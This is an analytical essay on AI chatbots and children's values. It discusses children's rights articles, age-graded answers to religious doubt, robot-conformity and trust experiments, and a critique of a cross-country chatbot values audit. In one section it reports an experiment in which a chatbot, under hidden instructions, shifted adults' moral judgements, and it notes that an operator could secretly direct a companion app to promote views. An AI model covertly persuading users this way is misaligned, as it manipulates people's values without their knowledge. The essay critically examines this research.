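The philosopher Claudia Mills questioned Feinberg's view in a 2003 article, "The Child's Right to an Open Future?" She argued that no upbringing can keep every future open, and that trying to do so isn't obviously good for a child. A girl who trains as a gymnast six afternoons a week won't become a concert violinist, and if she does a little of both, she will probably become neither. Similarly, a boy whose parents take him to a mosque, a church and a temple on successive weekends learns what it is like to visit them, but not what it is like to belong to one. Sampling is itself a way of life that closes off the others. Galston shares her doubts about a right to an open future.

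Feinberg's defenders can point out that he asked parents to leave a child with as many opportunities as possible, not all of them. This doesn't help much, because nobody knows how to count opportunities, and ten trivial ones may be worth less than one good one. An upbringing should instead protect the child's ability to change course, which requires her to know that other lives exist, to be able to think about them, and not to be terrified of leaving her own. The gymnast keeps that ability when she gives up the violin, but a boy who believes his family will never speak to him again if he stops praying may lose it.

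This reply is convincing, but it gives up the literal idea of an open future and ends up close to Brighouse and Swift's concern for autonomy. It also shows where Mills's objection applies to AI. A chatbot that presents ten religions as a menu offers the sampling she criticises, and a devout family can reasonably say that it misrepresents what faith is. But asking a question takes far less of a child's time than gymnastics does, so a Hindu girl can spend five minutes asking what Buddhists believe without closing off any other option.

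### The same question at six, eleven and sixteen

A child asks an AI system, "My parents make me go to services. Do I have to believe it?" Suppose the system knows the child's age, the parents have given no instructions about religion, and nothing suggests the child is in danger.

A six-year-old would probably be talking to a toy or using a parent's phone. The system should keep its answer short: "Your mum and dad decide whether you go. It's all right to wonder about it. You could ask them what they like about going." Articles 5 and 18 support the first sentence, because parents have the main responsibility for guiding her. Article 14 supports the second, because she has freedom of thought at any age, and article 12 supports the third, which helps her tell her parents what she thinks. The developer should leave out any claim that nobody can see her thoughts, because many families teach that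 God can.

At this age the system needs to keep very little from her parents. They may read or hear the conversation, and the system should tell her so in words she understands. Article 16 still protects her from the company, which shouldn't use her question to build a profile of her or pass the question to anyone else. The system has no reason to alert her parents to an ordinary doubt. If she said someone was hurting her, article 19, on protection from violence, would call for a trained person to step in, and the system shouldn't notify a parent she had named as the one doing it.

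The 11-year-old should get more information and a choice about what to do with it: "You can go to services and still be unsure what you believe. At your age, your parents can usually decide whether you go. Lots of religious people have doubts, and some people decide they don't believe. Do you want to hear what your own religion says about doubt, or think about how to bring this up at home?" Articles 13 and 17 support giving her the information, including the fact that some people leave. Article 12 supports helping her prepare for the conversation, and article 5 supports directing her towards her parents. Ending with a question is also consistent with Lansdown's point that a child may not want to decide anything yet.

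Her conversations with the system should now stay private. Her parents could see that she uses it, for how long, and which protections are on. They shouldn't get a list of topics, because "religion, 20 minutes" would reveal her interest almost as surely as a transcript would. She should know in advance what they can see. The system should involve a parent if she appears to be at risk of serious harm, and tell her first if that is safe. Article 16 supports her privacy, and the Committee's rule that monitoring must be proportionate supports limiting what parents see. Article 19 supports the exception for serious harm, and involving someone else if her parents are the danger.

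By 16, the child can get the direct answer he asked for: "No. Your parents can't make you believe, though they may be able to make you attend. Whether you have to go depends on the law where you live and on what would happen at home if you refused. I can give you the best case for staying and for leaving, or help you plan what to say." In Germany the system could be more definite, because a 1921 law lets children choose their own religion at 14. Articles 13 and 14 support both the direct answer and the offer to argue each side. Article 14 should also keep the system from pushing him to leave his religion, because the company has no more right to control his conscience than his parents do.

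Everything he asks should stay private, including the fact that he asked. The system should tell a parent only if he agrees, or if his life is at serious risk and the parent isn't the source of that risk. Article 16 is the main support for this privacy. English medical law, which presumes that a 16-year-old can consent to treatment, is a helpful comparison but doesn't decide the question. Article 5 still applies because he is under 18, but at his age it supports what the Committee calls "an exchange on an equal footing" with his parents. The system can encourage him to have that exchange, as the doctor in Lord Fraser's guidelines would.

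### Where the articles conflict

The articles conflict most when the child is 11. Under articles 14(2) and 18, her parents have a right to direct her religious life and the main responsibility for her upbringing, but they can't direct her through a doubt that she can keep private under article 16. Keri Rodrigues, who wanted to answer her son's questions about sin herself, could fairly object that a private conversation takes away that chance, even if the chatbot often suggests that he talk to his mother.

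Privacy should still take priority here. Parents who don't see their daughter's question can ask her what she thinks about church, and may well get an honest answer, but once they have read her doubts she can't make them forget. This conclusion comes from weighing the likely harms, and the text of the treaty doesn't require it. Parents who believe their child's salvation is at stake would weigh the harms differently.

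A second conflict concerns attendance at religious services. Parents who listen carefully to a 15-year-old's objections and then take him anyway have complied with article 12, which gives his views weight but doesn't let him decide. They may still have interfered with his freedom of religion under article 14. The treaty doesn't define when guidance becomes compulsion, and appealing to the child's best interests doesn't settle the question, because both sides will do so.

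Articles 13 and 17 can also conflict with each other, and article 17 conflicts with itself because it gives a child a right both to diverse information and to guidelines that protect her from injurious material. Families can disagree about whether an atheist's argument is information or an injury. The Committee's position that filters should stop only harmful material helps only if people agree about what is harmful. For religion, the better reading is surely that disagreement alone doesn't injure a child, although the Hawkins County parents denied something close to this.

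The treaty also assumes that parents know enough to guide their children. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) found that children in the countries it surveyed were more than three times as likely as their parents or caregivers to use AI, and that one in ten turned to it for advice about things that worried them. Many of these parents know plenty about religion but very little about chatbots, so they may need help before they can give the guidance described in article 5.

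### Judging capacity in a chat window

All three answers were based on the assumption that the system had the child's age. Critics of the fourth view can object that it rarely does, and that age alone wouldn't be enough to judge a child's capacity. A bookish 10-year-old may write like a teenager, and a 15-year-old writing in his third language may seem much younger than he is. Children also lie about their ages, pass the phone to a brother, and paste in questions that somebody else wrote.

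Human assessors struggle too. Lansdown lists four elements of competence, borrowed mainly from medicine. The child must be able to:

- understand and communicate the relevant information;
- think and choose with some independence;
- weigh benefits, risks and harms;
- draw on a fairly stable set of values.

She concedes that definitions of competence are poor and that few people have the skill to assess it. The second element is especially a problem for a chatbot, because a child who has been talking to it for an hour may be repeating its opinions. The fourth is a problem for the whole view, because the question is who should shape a child's values before they become stable.

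Age limits are easier to apply, and UNICEF accepts that they are necessary in some contexts, but it concludes that age alone is "never an adequate proxy" for a child's actual capacities. Lansdown sets out four ways to write the law: fixed ages, no ages, fixed ages that a child can override by proving competence, and a mixture that keeps ages only for rights that adults are likely to abuse or neglect. Gillick and the presumption at 16 together come close to the third. The fourth suits chatbots better, because a chatbot can't hold a hearing to assess a child's competence.

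In practice, this means the system considers how risky a question is more than how mature the child is. Nearly any child who asks whether she has to believe something can safely hear that it's all right to wonder. The system should use simpler words for a small child, but it doesn't need proof that an 11-year-old is mature before answering. Questions about drugs or sexual role play are riskier, so an age limit is justified for them even though it is a crude measure of maturity.

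Which mistake about a user's age is safer also depends on the subject. OpenAI's policy of applying its teenage rules when a user's age is in doubt is sensible for dangerous content, but treating users as younger than they are would be a bad rule for privacy. A 16-year-old may lose his home if a system mistakes him for a six-year-old and shows his father the conversation, whereas parents lose very little if it mistakes their six-year-old for a 16-year-old and keeps her question about church private. When age is uncertain, a system should therefore apply the rules for younger users to risky material and the rules for older users to confidences about belief.

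Measuring capacity well would also require a company to study the child, which it could do by comparing her vocabulary over several months or inferring her emotional state from how she writes. The Committee wants companies to collect as little data as age checks allow, and it is suspicious of systems that infer a child's inner life. A company that assessed capacity very accurately in order to apply article 5 might therefore violate article 16.

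Someone also has to write the assessment. If OpenAI decides which questions a 13-year-old is ready to have answered, the company regains much of the authority that this view would give the child. Publishing the thresholds and letting children challenge them would reduce the problem. The Committee already asks governments to make sure that companies consult children when they develop products.

### Protection that children can avoid

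Children can also challenge a system they find too restrictive by using a different one. Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026), in *Open Problem*, call one version of this "protective-design pre-emption". They argue that children get used to general chatbots before AI products made for children arrive, and that these products then struggle to win them over. Khanmigo requires a paid subscription for children, and German pupils can use a school chatbot called AIS.chat only when a teacher grants access. ChatGPT is free and opens in a browser. Estonia gave students their own learning app, but after the first year they still used other platforms more often, and many complained about how many questions the app asked.

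The paper doesn't discuss the Convention or children's right to take part in decisions, so it is only indirectly relevant to the conflict between protection and participation. It also describes a problem whose effect, Hallitschke and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has systematically measured. The Estonian students may simply have found the other chatbots better.

If the effect is real, however, it weakens the case for putting protection first and participation later. A 14-year-old who learns that the family chatbot reports her questions about God can ask a different one that does not report them and has fewer safeguards. Her parents would then know less, and she would lose any help the first chatbot might have given her in an emergency. In that case, privacy would help protect her. Developers would also have a reason to ask teenagers what they would put up with before designing a system for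 them. This argument applies much less to a six-year-old, whose parents can still take the toy away.

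## Do children take on values from AI systems?

All four views assume that AI systems can affect what children value. If AI systems can't, a father who wants a Catholic chatbot and a developer who wants an even-handed one have little to argue about. The evidence so far is thin. In experiments, young children went along with robots that were plainly wrong, and young teenagers felt closer to a chatbot that claimed to care. A chatbot instructed to persuade also shifted young adults' moral judgements. But nobody seems to have shown that ordinary use of AI changes a child's values.

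These experiments measure different things. Suppose a chatbot tells an 11-year-old that what she believes about God is up to her. If she repeats this only to avoid disagreeing with the chatbot, she is conforming. If she accepts it as true, she trusts the chatbot. If she comes back the next evening because the conversation comforted her, she may be getting attached. Her values have changed only if, months later and without the chatbot, she relies on her own judgement about religion more than she otherwise would have. Conformity, trust and attachment might each lead to that change, but a child can repeat an answer without believing it or be attached to something without taking its advice.

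### Robots that gave the wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student answered in a group whose other members were secretly working for Asch, and on most trials those members all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them on about a third of those trials.

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the line-matching experiment with robots. Sixty adults did the task alone, with three people, or with three small humanoid robots. The adults made more mistakes when the people were wrong, but not when the robots were. The researchers then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in Plymouth, England, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. On the 12 trials out of 18 in which the robots were wrong, the children with robots were less accurate than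 the children on their own, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. Each trial had two wrong lines to choose from, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. The robots made no clear difference on the six trials they answered correctly, which suggests that they weren't just distracting the children.

This is fairly good evidence that young children conform to robots, but weak evidence that they take on values from them. The children answered aloud in front of the robots, and people tend to conform less when they write their answers privately. Nobody seems to have asked the children afterwards which line they really thought was right. They may also have been deferring to the adult running the test, who treated the robots as fellow participants. No group of children did the task with other children, so the study can't show whether robots influence a child more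 or less than classmates do.

A chatbot at home also differs from three robots that always agree with one another. Asch found that a single dissenter greatly reduced conformity, and most children have a parent, sibling or friend who will eventually disagree with a chatbot.

Many questions about values, however, lack the obvious right answer that the line test has. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, asked 17 adults at Ghent University to choose which of two words better described sets of pictures representing human values. The researchers had picked pictures that both words fitted about equally well. When two robots both disagreed with a participant's choice, the participant switched about a quarter of the time. A person loses nothing by switching between two suitable words, and other studies of adults have found conformity to robots in some tasks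 but not in others. Still, the adults who resisted the robots in the line test might have been more likely to conform on a question about loyalty.

### Sharing stickers and choosing beads

*Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* reports an experiment in which 61 children aged eight to ten took turns with a robot in four rounds of a game against a computer, and could give away stickers after each round. Some children saw a strongly prosocial robot and others a weakly prosocial one. Those who saw the strongly prosocial robot gave away more stickers, and the gap was clearest in the last round. The robot's behaviour affected whether children shared at all only in the first round.

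The children who played with the generous robot also thought sharing was more common among other children. This is the closest any of the robot experiments comes to showing a change in values, because children learn what others expect of them partly by noticing what others do. But both groups played with a robot, so the comparison can't show whether the generous robot made children more generous or the other robot made them less generous.

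*Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* found no effect, although it studied helping a robot rather than copying one. Researchers varied two of the robot's characteristics and watched whether young children would help it get an object it couldn't reach. Neither changed how much the children helped or how alive they thought the robot was. Young children help many people, including strangers and those who have behaved badly, so perhaps a designer can do little to change how helpful they are.

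A robot's approval can affect children's small choices. In *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025) had 22 children aged six to 11 in Paris make a necklace with a robot that looked happy or sad in response to each bead. In 241 of 264 choices (about 91%), the children kept the bead if the robot looked happy and replaced it if the robot looked sad. A robot that showed emotion with both its face and its body had no more effect than one that used only one of them.

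The children knew they were making the necklace with the robot, however, so swapping a blue bead for a red one when it looked sad was a considerate way to play and didn't mean they had changed their minds about blue. If a child later avoids telling a companion app things that seem to disappoint it, the app's approval may be having a more serious effect. The pilot study didn't test for that, and it had no robot with a neutral expression for comparison.

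### Whom children trust, and about what

In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) tested trust by having 94 Italian children, in groups aged three, five, seven and nine, guess which of two boxes hid a doll. Each child played once with an adult and once with a robot. The partner always guessed first, and its early guesses were right. The researchers counted a child as trusting the partner once the child had followed three guesses in a row. The partner then guessed wrongly until the child stopped following it. Finally, it guessed correctly again so that the researchers could see whether trust returned.

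The children trusted the robot about as much as they trusted the adult. Three-year-olds were more trusting than the older children, whichever partner they had. After the researchers adjusted for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes, three-year-olds trusted the adult more by about one point on a scale from 0 to 8, and seven-year-olds trusted the robot more by about 1.3. These preferences appeared only after the adjustment, so they are a weak basis for claims about the ages at which children trust machines more than people.

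Even three-year-olds thought the robot could perceive and know less than a person, yet children followed it just as readily. Google's advice that parents explain to children that Gemini isn't a person may therefore limit its influence less than parents hope. Children who did better on the theory-of-mind tests also tended to trust both partners less, with good reason, since neither partner could see where the doll was. But most of those correlations pooled children of different ages, so they may partly reflect other changes that come with age.

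Children may also trust the same machine on some subjects and not others. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed 287 American children aged six to nine pictures of robots that differed only in colour. They told the children that one robot had a mind, so it could remember things and work things out, and that another had a heart, so it could feel love and knew what was nice and what was mean. In the last of three studies, half of the 96 children heard these two robots give an unfamiliar object different names. From about age seven and a half, children believed the robot with a mind more often than chance would predict.

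The other half imagined giving stickers, toys and cookies to children who had none, and chose which robot's amount to match. They showed no preference at any age between the robot with a mind and the one with a heart, although children in the two earlier studies had rated the robot with a heart as nicer. The children never met a robot and had to match one of the two, so the study can't show how far they would follow any robot on sharing.

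Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi also cite earlier research in which children preferred technology as a source of facts but not of personal, emotional or moral advice. That fits Common Sense Media's finding that far more children would go to a chatbot first for help with schoolwork than with their feelings. This should reassure parents a little if their children have somebody else to ask. It's less reassuring about AI toys, because the children under seven and a half didn't yet prefer the robot with a mind, even for facts. Among teenagers, 13- and 14-year-olds are more likely than older ones to trust AI companions, according to Live Science's *How AI companions are changing teenagers' behavior in surprising and sinister ways*.

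### Feeling close to a chatbot

The best experiment on attachment used chatbots instead of robots, although its participants only read conversations. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15 for *I am here for you*. Each person read two transcripts of about 175 words, in which a student complains that classmates ignored the student's ideas for a group project. In the "relational" transcript, the chatbot says it cares and will always be there to listen. In the "transparent" one, it mentions that AI doesn't have feelings and describes what often helps students in that situation. Both end with the student planning to speak to the group.

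The young people rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Questions behind the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 1 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 5 |
| Liking | 4.38 | 3.77 | 5 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 1 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 1 |

The difference in closeness is the largest and the most convincing. The result for trust is weaker. The researchers reported that the results for closeness, liking and human-likeness held up after they accounted for other factors, such as how often a child used ChatGPT, but they didn't list trust. They also concluded that the young people found both chatbots equally helpful. That is doubtful, because the gap in helpfulness, though not statistically significant in their analysis, was bigger than the gap in trust.

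Among the young people willing to chat with at least one of the two chatbots, 67% preferred the relational one and 14% the transparent one. Parents choosing for their children also preferred the relational one, but by a smaller margin, 53% to 29%. The rest liked both equally.

Kim and colleagues describe the young people who preferred the relational chatbot as more socially and emotionally vulnerable than those who preferred the transparent one. Their parents reported poorer family relationships (46.6 against 51.9), and they had more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). The two groups didn't differ clearly in depression. On these scales the average in the reference population is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so the group that preferred the relational chatbot was about average in anxiety and the other group was below average.

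Still, children who get less warmth at home probably find a warm chatbot more appealing. The study can't show that chatbots make such children dependent, since nobody in it talked to one. It also didn't test whether closeness makes a child more likely to adopt a chatbot's opinions, because both chatbots gave much the same advice. Brighouse and Swift think children learn values from people they admire and want to resemble. If that extends to chatbots, warmth would matter a great deal. A researcher could test this by having a warm chatbot and a plain one recommend the same debatable action, such as lying to spare a friend's feelings.

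The results give some support to OpenAI's rule that its chatbot shouldn't hint to teenagers that it has feelings. They also suggest that the rule will make many teenagers like the chatbot less, and some may look for a warmer one.

### Five minutes of moral persuasion

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, come closest to measuring a change in values, but they didn't study children. Their 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, had an average age of almost 23. Each participant rated eight examples of bad behaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The examples included a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job and a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him.

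After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the example and had hidden instructions to shift the person's view. It was told to argue for leniency if the rating was above five and for a stricter view if it was below five. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs are better. The participants then rated the behaviour again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

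When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating among the 26 people in that comparison rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average among 47 people fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after the harmless chats. Teng and colleagues contrast these two-week effects with an earlier finding that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days.

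The researchers say that the effect strengthened over the two weeks. The standardised effect sizes did grow, but the further change in the ratings themselves wasn't statistically significant in either direction and could easily be chance.

Another problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, so regression to the mean would look like persuasion. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing the persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of five. They still found the immediate effect.

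The study provides much stronger evidence of an immediate shift than of one lasting two weeks. Over the two weeks, the control ratings that had started above five fell without any persuasion, while the matching persuaded ratings stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the persuaded and unpersuaded ratings also shrank, and they don't report whether a clear gap remained.

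Even the immediate shift may not be entirely due to persuasion. The control chatbot talked about cats and dogs, so discussing nepotism for five minutes with any sensible partner might also have moderated people's ratings. A better control would have discussed the same example without taking a side. The researchers also chose moderately serious examples, which left room for ratings to move. The persuasive chats had no consistent effect on how much punishment people wanted, and a person can lower their rating of nepotism from 7 to 6.5 without changing their values.

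It's hard to say how much of this would apply to children. Seven- to nine-year-olds went along with robots that adults ignored, so a persuasive chatbot might influence them more than it does adults. But it might also influence them less, if they get bored after two minutes of gentle questions about a judge's conflict of interest.

Ordinary use also differs from the experiment because general chatbots don't usually have instructions to push users away from their first opinions, and their tendency to agree with people would more often strengthen those opinions. The experiment is a better guide to a companion app whose operator has secretly told it to promote a view. It also suggests that the father who instructs a chatbot to make his daughter a Catholic could have some effect, at least in the short term. But the participants had only about 20 minutes of persuasion, while a child may talk to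 a companion for hundreds of hours.

### Months and years

The experiments with children are very short compared with a childhood.

| Study | Ages | Contact with the robot or chatbot | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | 7–9 | 18 line judgements | During the task |
| *Can social robots affect children's prosocial behavior?* | 8–10 | Four rounds of a game | After the last round |
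| Zibetti and colleagues | 6–11 | 12 choices of bead | During the game |
| Di Dio and colleagues | 3–9 | One game of 10 to 20 minutes with each partner | During the game |
| Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi | 6–9 | Pictures and descriptions only | Same session |
| Kim and colleagues | 11–15 | Two transcripts to read | Same session |
| Teng and colleagues | Adults, average 23 | Four persuasive chats of five minutes | 14 to 16 days later |

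No published study appears to have followed children for months or years to measure whether AI changes their values. The nearest long study is about loneliness in adults. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 people in four Western countries for 12 months. When people used social chatbots more, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the clear link was that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. A study of children's values could have the same difficulty telling cause from effect, since a boy who is already losing his faith may ask a chatbot about atheism more often.

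A larger sample wouldn't solve this. *Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI* (2026) uses a survey of 42,772 Czech teenagers, enough to compare small groups very precisely. But comparing how teenagers with high and low self-esteem use AI can't establish whether the self-esteem or the AI use came first.

Vian Bakir, a professor at Bangor University, thinks it's clear that teenagers have relationships with AI systems, but says the effect of growing up surrounded by technology that seems empathic is "not yet known" (Bangor University, *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions*, 2026). Researchers at Arizona State University want studies of how AI affects adolescents over time (ASU News, *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, 2026). They also point out that AI may help teenagers who have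 few other sources of guidance, including some who are disabled, LGBTQIA+ or living in rural areas. Long-term studies should therefore look for benefits as well as harm.

### Whether parents outweigh a chatbot

Parents could limit a chatbot's influence in two ways. They could outweigh it by passing on their own values more effectively, as a mother might by praying with her son every night. This raises *d* in the transmission formula. They could also teach a child to take the chatbot less seriously, for example by pointing out that it often makes things up. This lowers *w*, the AI's share of outside influence.

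None of the experiments measured either one. Vollmer and colleagues tested children at school without their parents, and Kim and colleagues asked parents for their opinions but didn't have them discuss the transcripts with their children. Family relationships may matter. The young people in Kim's study who preferred the warm chatbot had weaker relationships at home, and some of the more securely attached three-year-olds in Di Dio's study were quicker to trust the adult partner. Both findings are correlations, and neither involves a disagreement between a parent and a machine.

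Common Sense Media found that most children say they would take a big decision to a trusted adult first. This is probably better evidence that adults still have more influence than chatbots. But it only covers whom children say they would ask about big decisions, and a child who would ask her mother about university may still ask a chatbot about God.

### A study that would settle the question

A convincing study would randomly assign children to AI systems that differ in one value and measure the children's values later. For example, three groups could use homework assistants that differ only in their advice on whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. The first would favour telling the truth, the second would favour sparing the friend's feelings, and the third would explain both sides. Reasonable families disagree about this, and neither answer would do a child much harm. The researchers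 should assign whole schools rather than individual pupils, because friends copy each other.

The study would need to last at least a year and include children of about seven, 11 and 15. Six months after the researchers removed the assistant, interviewers who didn't know which version a child had used would privately ask the child about honesty. They could also watch what the child does when a classmate shows her a bad drawing. These checks would distinguish a lasting value from conformity. To see whether parents filter the assistant's influence, the researchers could ask half of the parents in each group to talk about honesty at home every week, without showing them the child's chats.

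Such a study would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / Δ²

children to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, where *p* is the average share of children who hold the value and Δ is the difference between the groups. In the invented example of the family with a strong influence, the AI lowered the child's chance of sharing the parents' trait from 0.72 to 0.68. To detect a difference that small, researchers would need about 2,100 children in each group. The family with less influence saw a fall from 0.44 to 0.36, which would take about 600. Assigning whole schools would raise both numbers. Vollmer and colleagues had 22 children in their robot group.

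A randomised trial of this kind is possible. Guingrich and Graziano used the method to study the social effects of chatbots in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. But few parents would let researchers randomly choose what a chatbot tells their child about God, and a result about white lies might not apply to religion, which many families work much harder to pass on.

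For religion, researchers may have to rely on changes that companies make anyway. They could compare teenagers just under 18, who are supposed to get ChatGPT for Teens, with those just over 18, who get the adult version, although many people also leave home at about that age. A better test would be for OpenAI to introduce its next change to the teenage rules for a random half of users first, and let independent researchers survey both halves a year later, with the families' consent.

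## Which values do the systems express?

Researchers can find out which values a chatbot's answers favour by asking it for advice and seeing whom the advice supports, without following children for years. The audits so far suggest that popular chatbots favour personal choice over family duty, but this evidence is weaker than it looks from the published numbers. In most audits, the researchers also pose as adults or give no age.

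### Questionnaires, dilemmas and real conversations

The easiest way to measure a chatbot's values is to give it a questionnaire written for people, because researchers can compare its answers with those of thousands of human respondents. But a chatbot that rates obedience as important on a questionnaire may still encourage a boy to ignore his father. Small changes in wording can also alter the answers. Johnson (2026) found in *Measuring the Machine* that Google's LaMDA model answered a question about family differently in 2022 depending on whether it used "not important" or "unimportant". Newer models may be more consistent.

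Researchers can instead describe a dilemma to a chatbot, ask what to do and score its advice. This is closer to how a teenager uses a chatbot. But someone has to decide which answers count as favouring the family, and a few invented dilemmas may not resemble the problems people bring.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that Anthropic analysed about 308,000 real conversations and found that Claude expressed values, with an emphasis on personal autonomy, in roughly 35% of exchanges. It is hard to tell from such data whether a value came from the chatbot or the user, since a person who writes about wanting independence will probably get an answer about independence. Outsiders also can't check private conversations, and presumably few of these users were children, because Anthropic limits its own app to adults.

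### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

In an audit published in April 2026, independent researcher Jeripity Venkata used the dilemma method to test whether chatbots' advice was individualist, putting a person's own choices first, or collectivist, putting obligations to family and community first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered ten dilemmas ending with "What should I do?" In one, a student's parents have gone into debt for a degree the student hates. In others, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need help at home, a family is ashamed that a relative wants to see a therapist, and an employee thinks a manager is making a costly mistake.

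For nine countries, each model was given each dilemma three times: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, each model was given each dilemma once, in English with no country named. This produced 840 replies, none of them refusals. The abstract refers to seven languages, but the paper lists nine, including English. The translations came from Google Translate, which may have lost some of what "family obligation" means in Hindi.

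Two other AI models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored every reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit averaged their scores. The two sets of scores correlated only moderately (0.575), and no human checked them. Both models received the user's country as input, so they may have scored identical advice differently for a German and a Korean.

The audit then compared the replies with the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which interviewed people around the world about their beliefs from 2017 to 2022. On average, the replies scored 0.76 points higher than the survey benchmark, so they were more individualist than the people they were supposed to suit. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini.

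The replies were clearly more individualist than the benchmark in eight of the ten dilemmas. The gap was largest when a husband wanted his wife to give up her career (1.85), when a family was pressing for an arranged marriage (1.78) and when an unhappy couple with children considered divorce (1.44). Advice about a religious event that clashed with a career opportunity almost matched the benchmark. Only the advice about challenging a manager was more deferential than the benchmark, by 0.26. Nigeria had the largest gap of any country (1.85), and Japan was the only country where the replies were less individualist than the benchmark (by 0.43).

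### The arranged marriage, step by step

In the arranged-marriage dilemma, the user's family has found someone educated, respectable and financially stable, but the user feels no emotional connection. The relatives say that feelings grow after commitment, and they have already begun making plans.

Suppose a chatbot replies that the user has no obligation to go ahead and should kindly tell the family so. If one judge gives the reply a 4 and the other a 5, it scores 4.5. The audit's benchmark for India on this dilemma is 2.39, so for an Indian user the gap is 4.5 − 2.39 = 2.11, which counts as a strong individualist bias. Japan's benchmark is 5.00, so for a Japanese user the same reply has a gap of −0.50 and counts as slightly too collectivist.

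The result therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, which according to the audit comes from a question about divorce. But the item it cites, number 45 in the World Values Survey questionnaire, is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Even a question about divorce would be only a rough guide to what people think of arranged marriage.

### A benchmark with the wrong questions

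Four of the audit's five benchmark items have labels that don't match the survey.

| Item | What the audit says it measures | What the survey asks about | Dilemmas that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Attitudes to authority | Confidence in the government | Degree chosen by parents, manager, doctor |
| 75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Wife's career |
| 45 | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
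| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Eldest child abroad, reporting a relative |
| 6 | Religion | How important religion is in life | Therapy, religious event |

The data files for individual countries match the questionnaire, at least for item 31 in the American file (World Values Survey (2024)) and item 75 in the German one (World Values Survey (2023)). The audit is unlikely to have used the right data and just printed the wrong item numbers, because its figures would then mean that Americans and Germans accept divorce slightly less than Indians do, which is very hard to believe. A check by another AI model, GPT-4o, didn't catch the problem, apparently because it only matched the dilemmas to the audit's labels.

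The scale is also doubtful. According to the audit, a benchmark of 5.00 means that a country's average answer was at the end of the survey's scale. Japan's 5.00 on religion would then mean that every Japanese respondent said religion was not at all important. More likely, the audit gave 5.00 to the most extreme country and placed the others relative to it. Scores for advice, where 3 means balanced, can't sensibly be compared with these relative scores.

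The survey has better questions. One is whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is very close to the eldest child's dilemma. Another is whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life.

The advice scores are more useful than the gaps because they don't depend on the benchmark. The figures below are the audit's published scores averaged by country.

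| Country | Average advice | Average benchmark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.7 |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 3.2 | +0.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| South Korea | 3.9 | 3.3 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |

The average reply scored about 3.8, so the chatbots leaned towards individualism, according to the AI judges. The replies for India were almost exactly balanced, yet the paper presents India as one of the two countries with the largest gaps. By the paper's own figures, Russia and China have larger gaps. Jeripity Venkata thinks the Japanese result shows that chatbots have absorbed old stereotypes of a group-minded Japan. The result may only mean that the benchmark for Japan was too high, because the advice for Japan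 was individualist too.

Naming a country made some difference. When Nigerian users wrote in English without naming their country, their prompts were identical to those from Americans, and the replies scored 4.17. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to 3.77. Few children will mention their country when they ask about a quarrel at home, so unless the app passes on their location, a girl in Lagos may get much the same advice as one in Chicago.

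The language of the question mattered less. When users named their country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. The audit tested three models, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### What chatbots say about themselves and about countries

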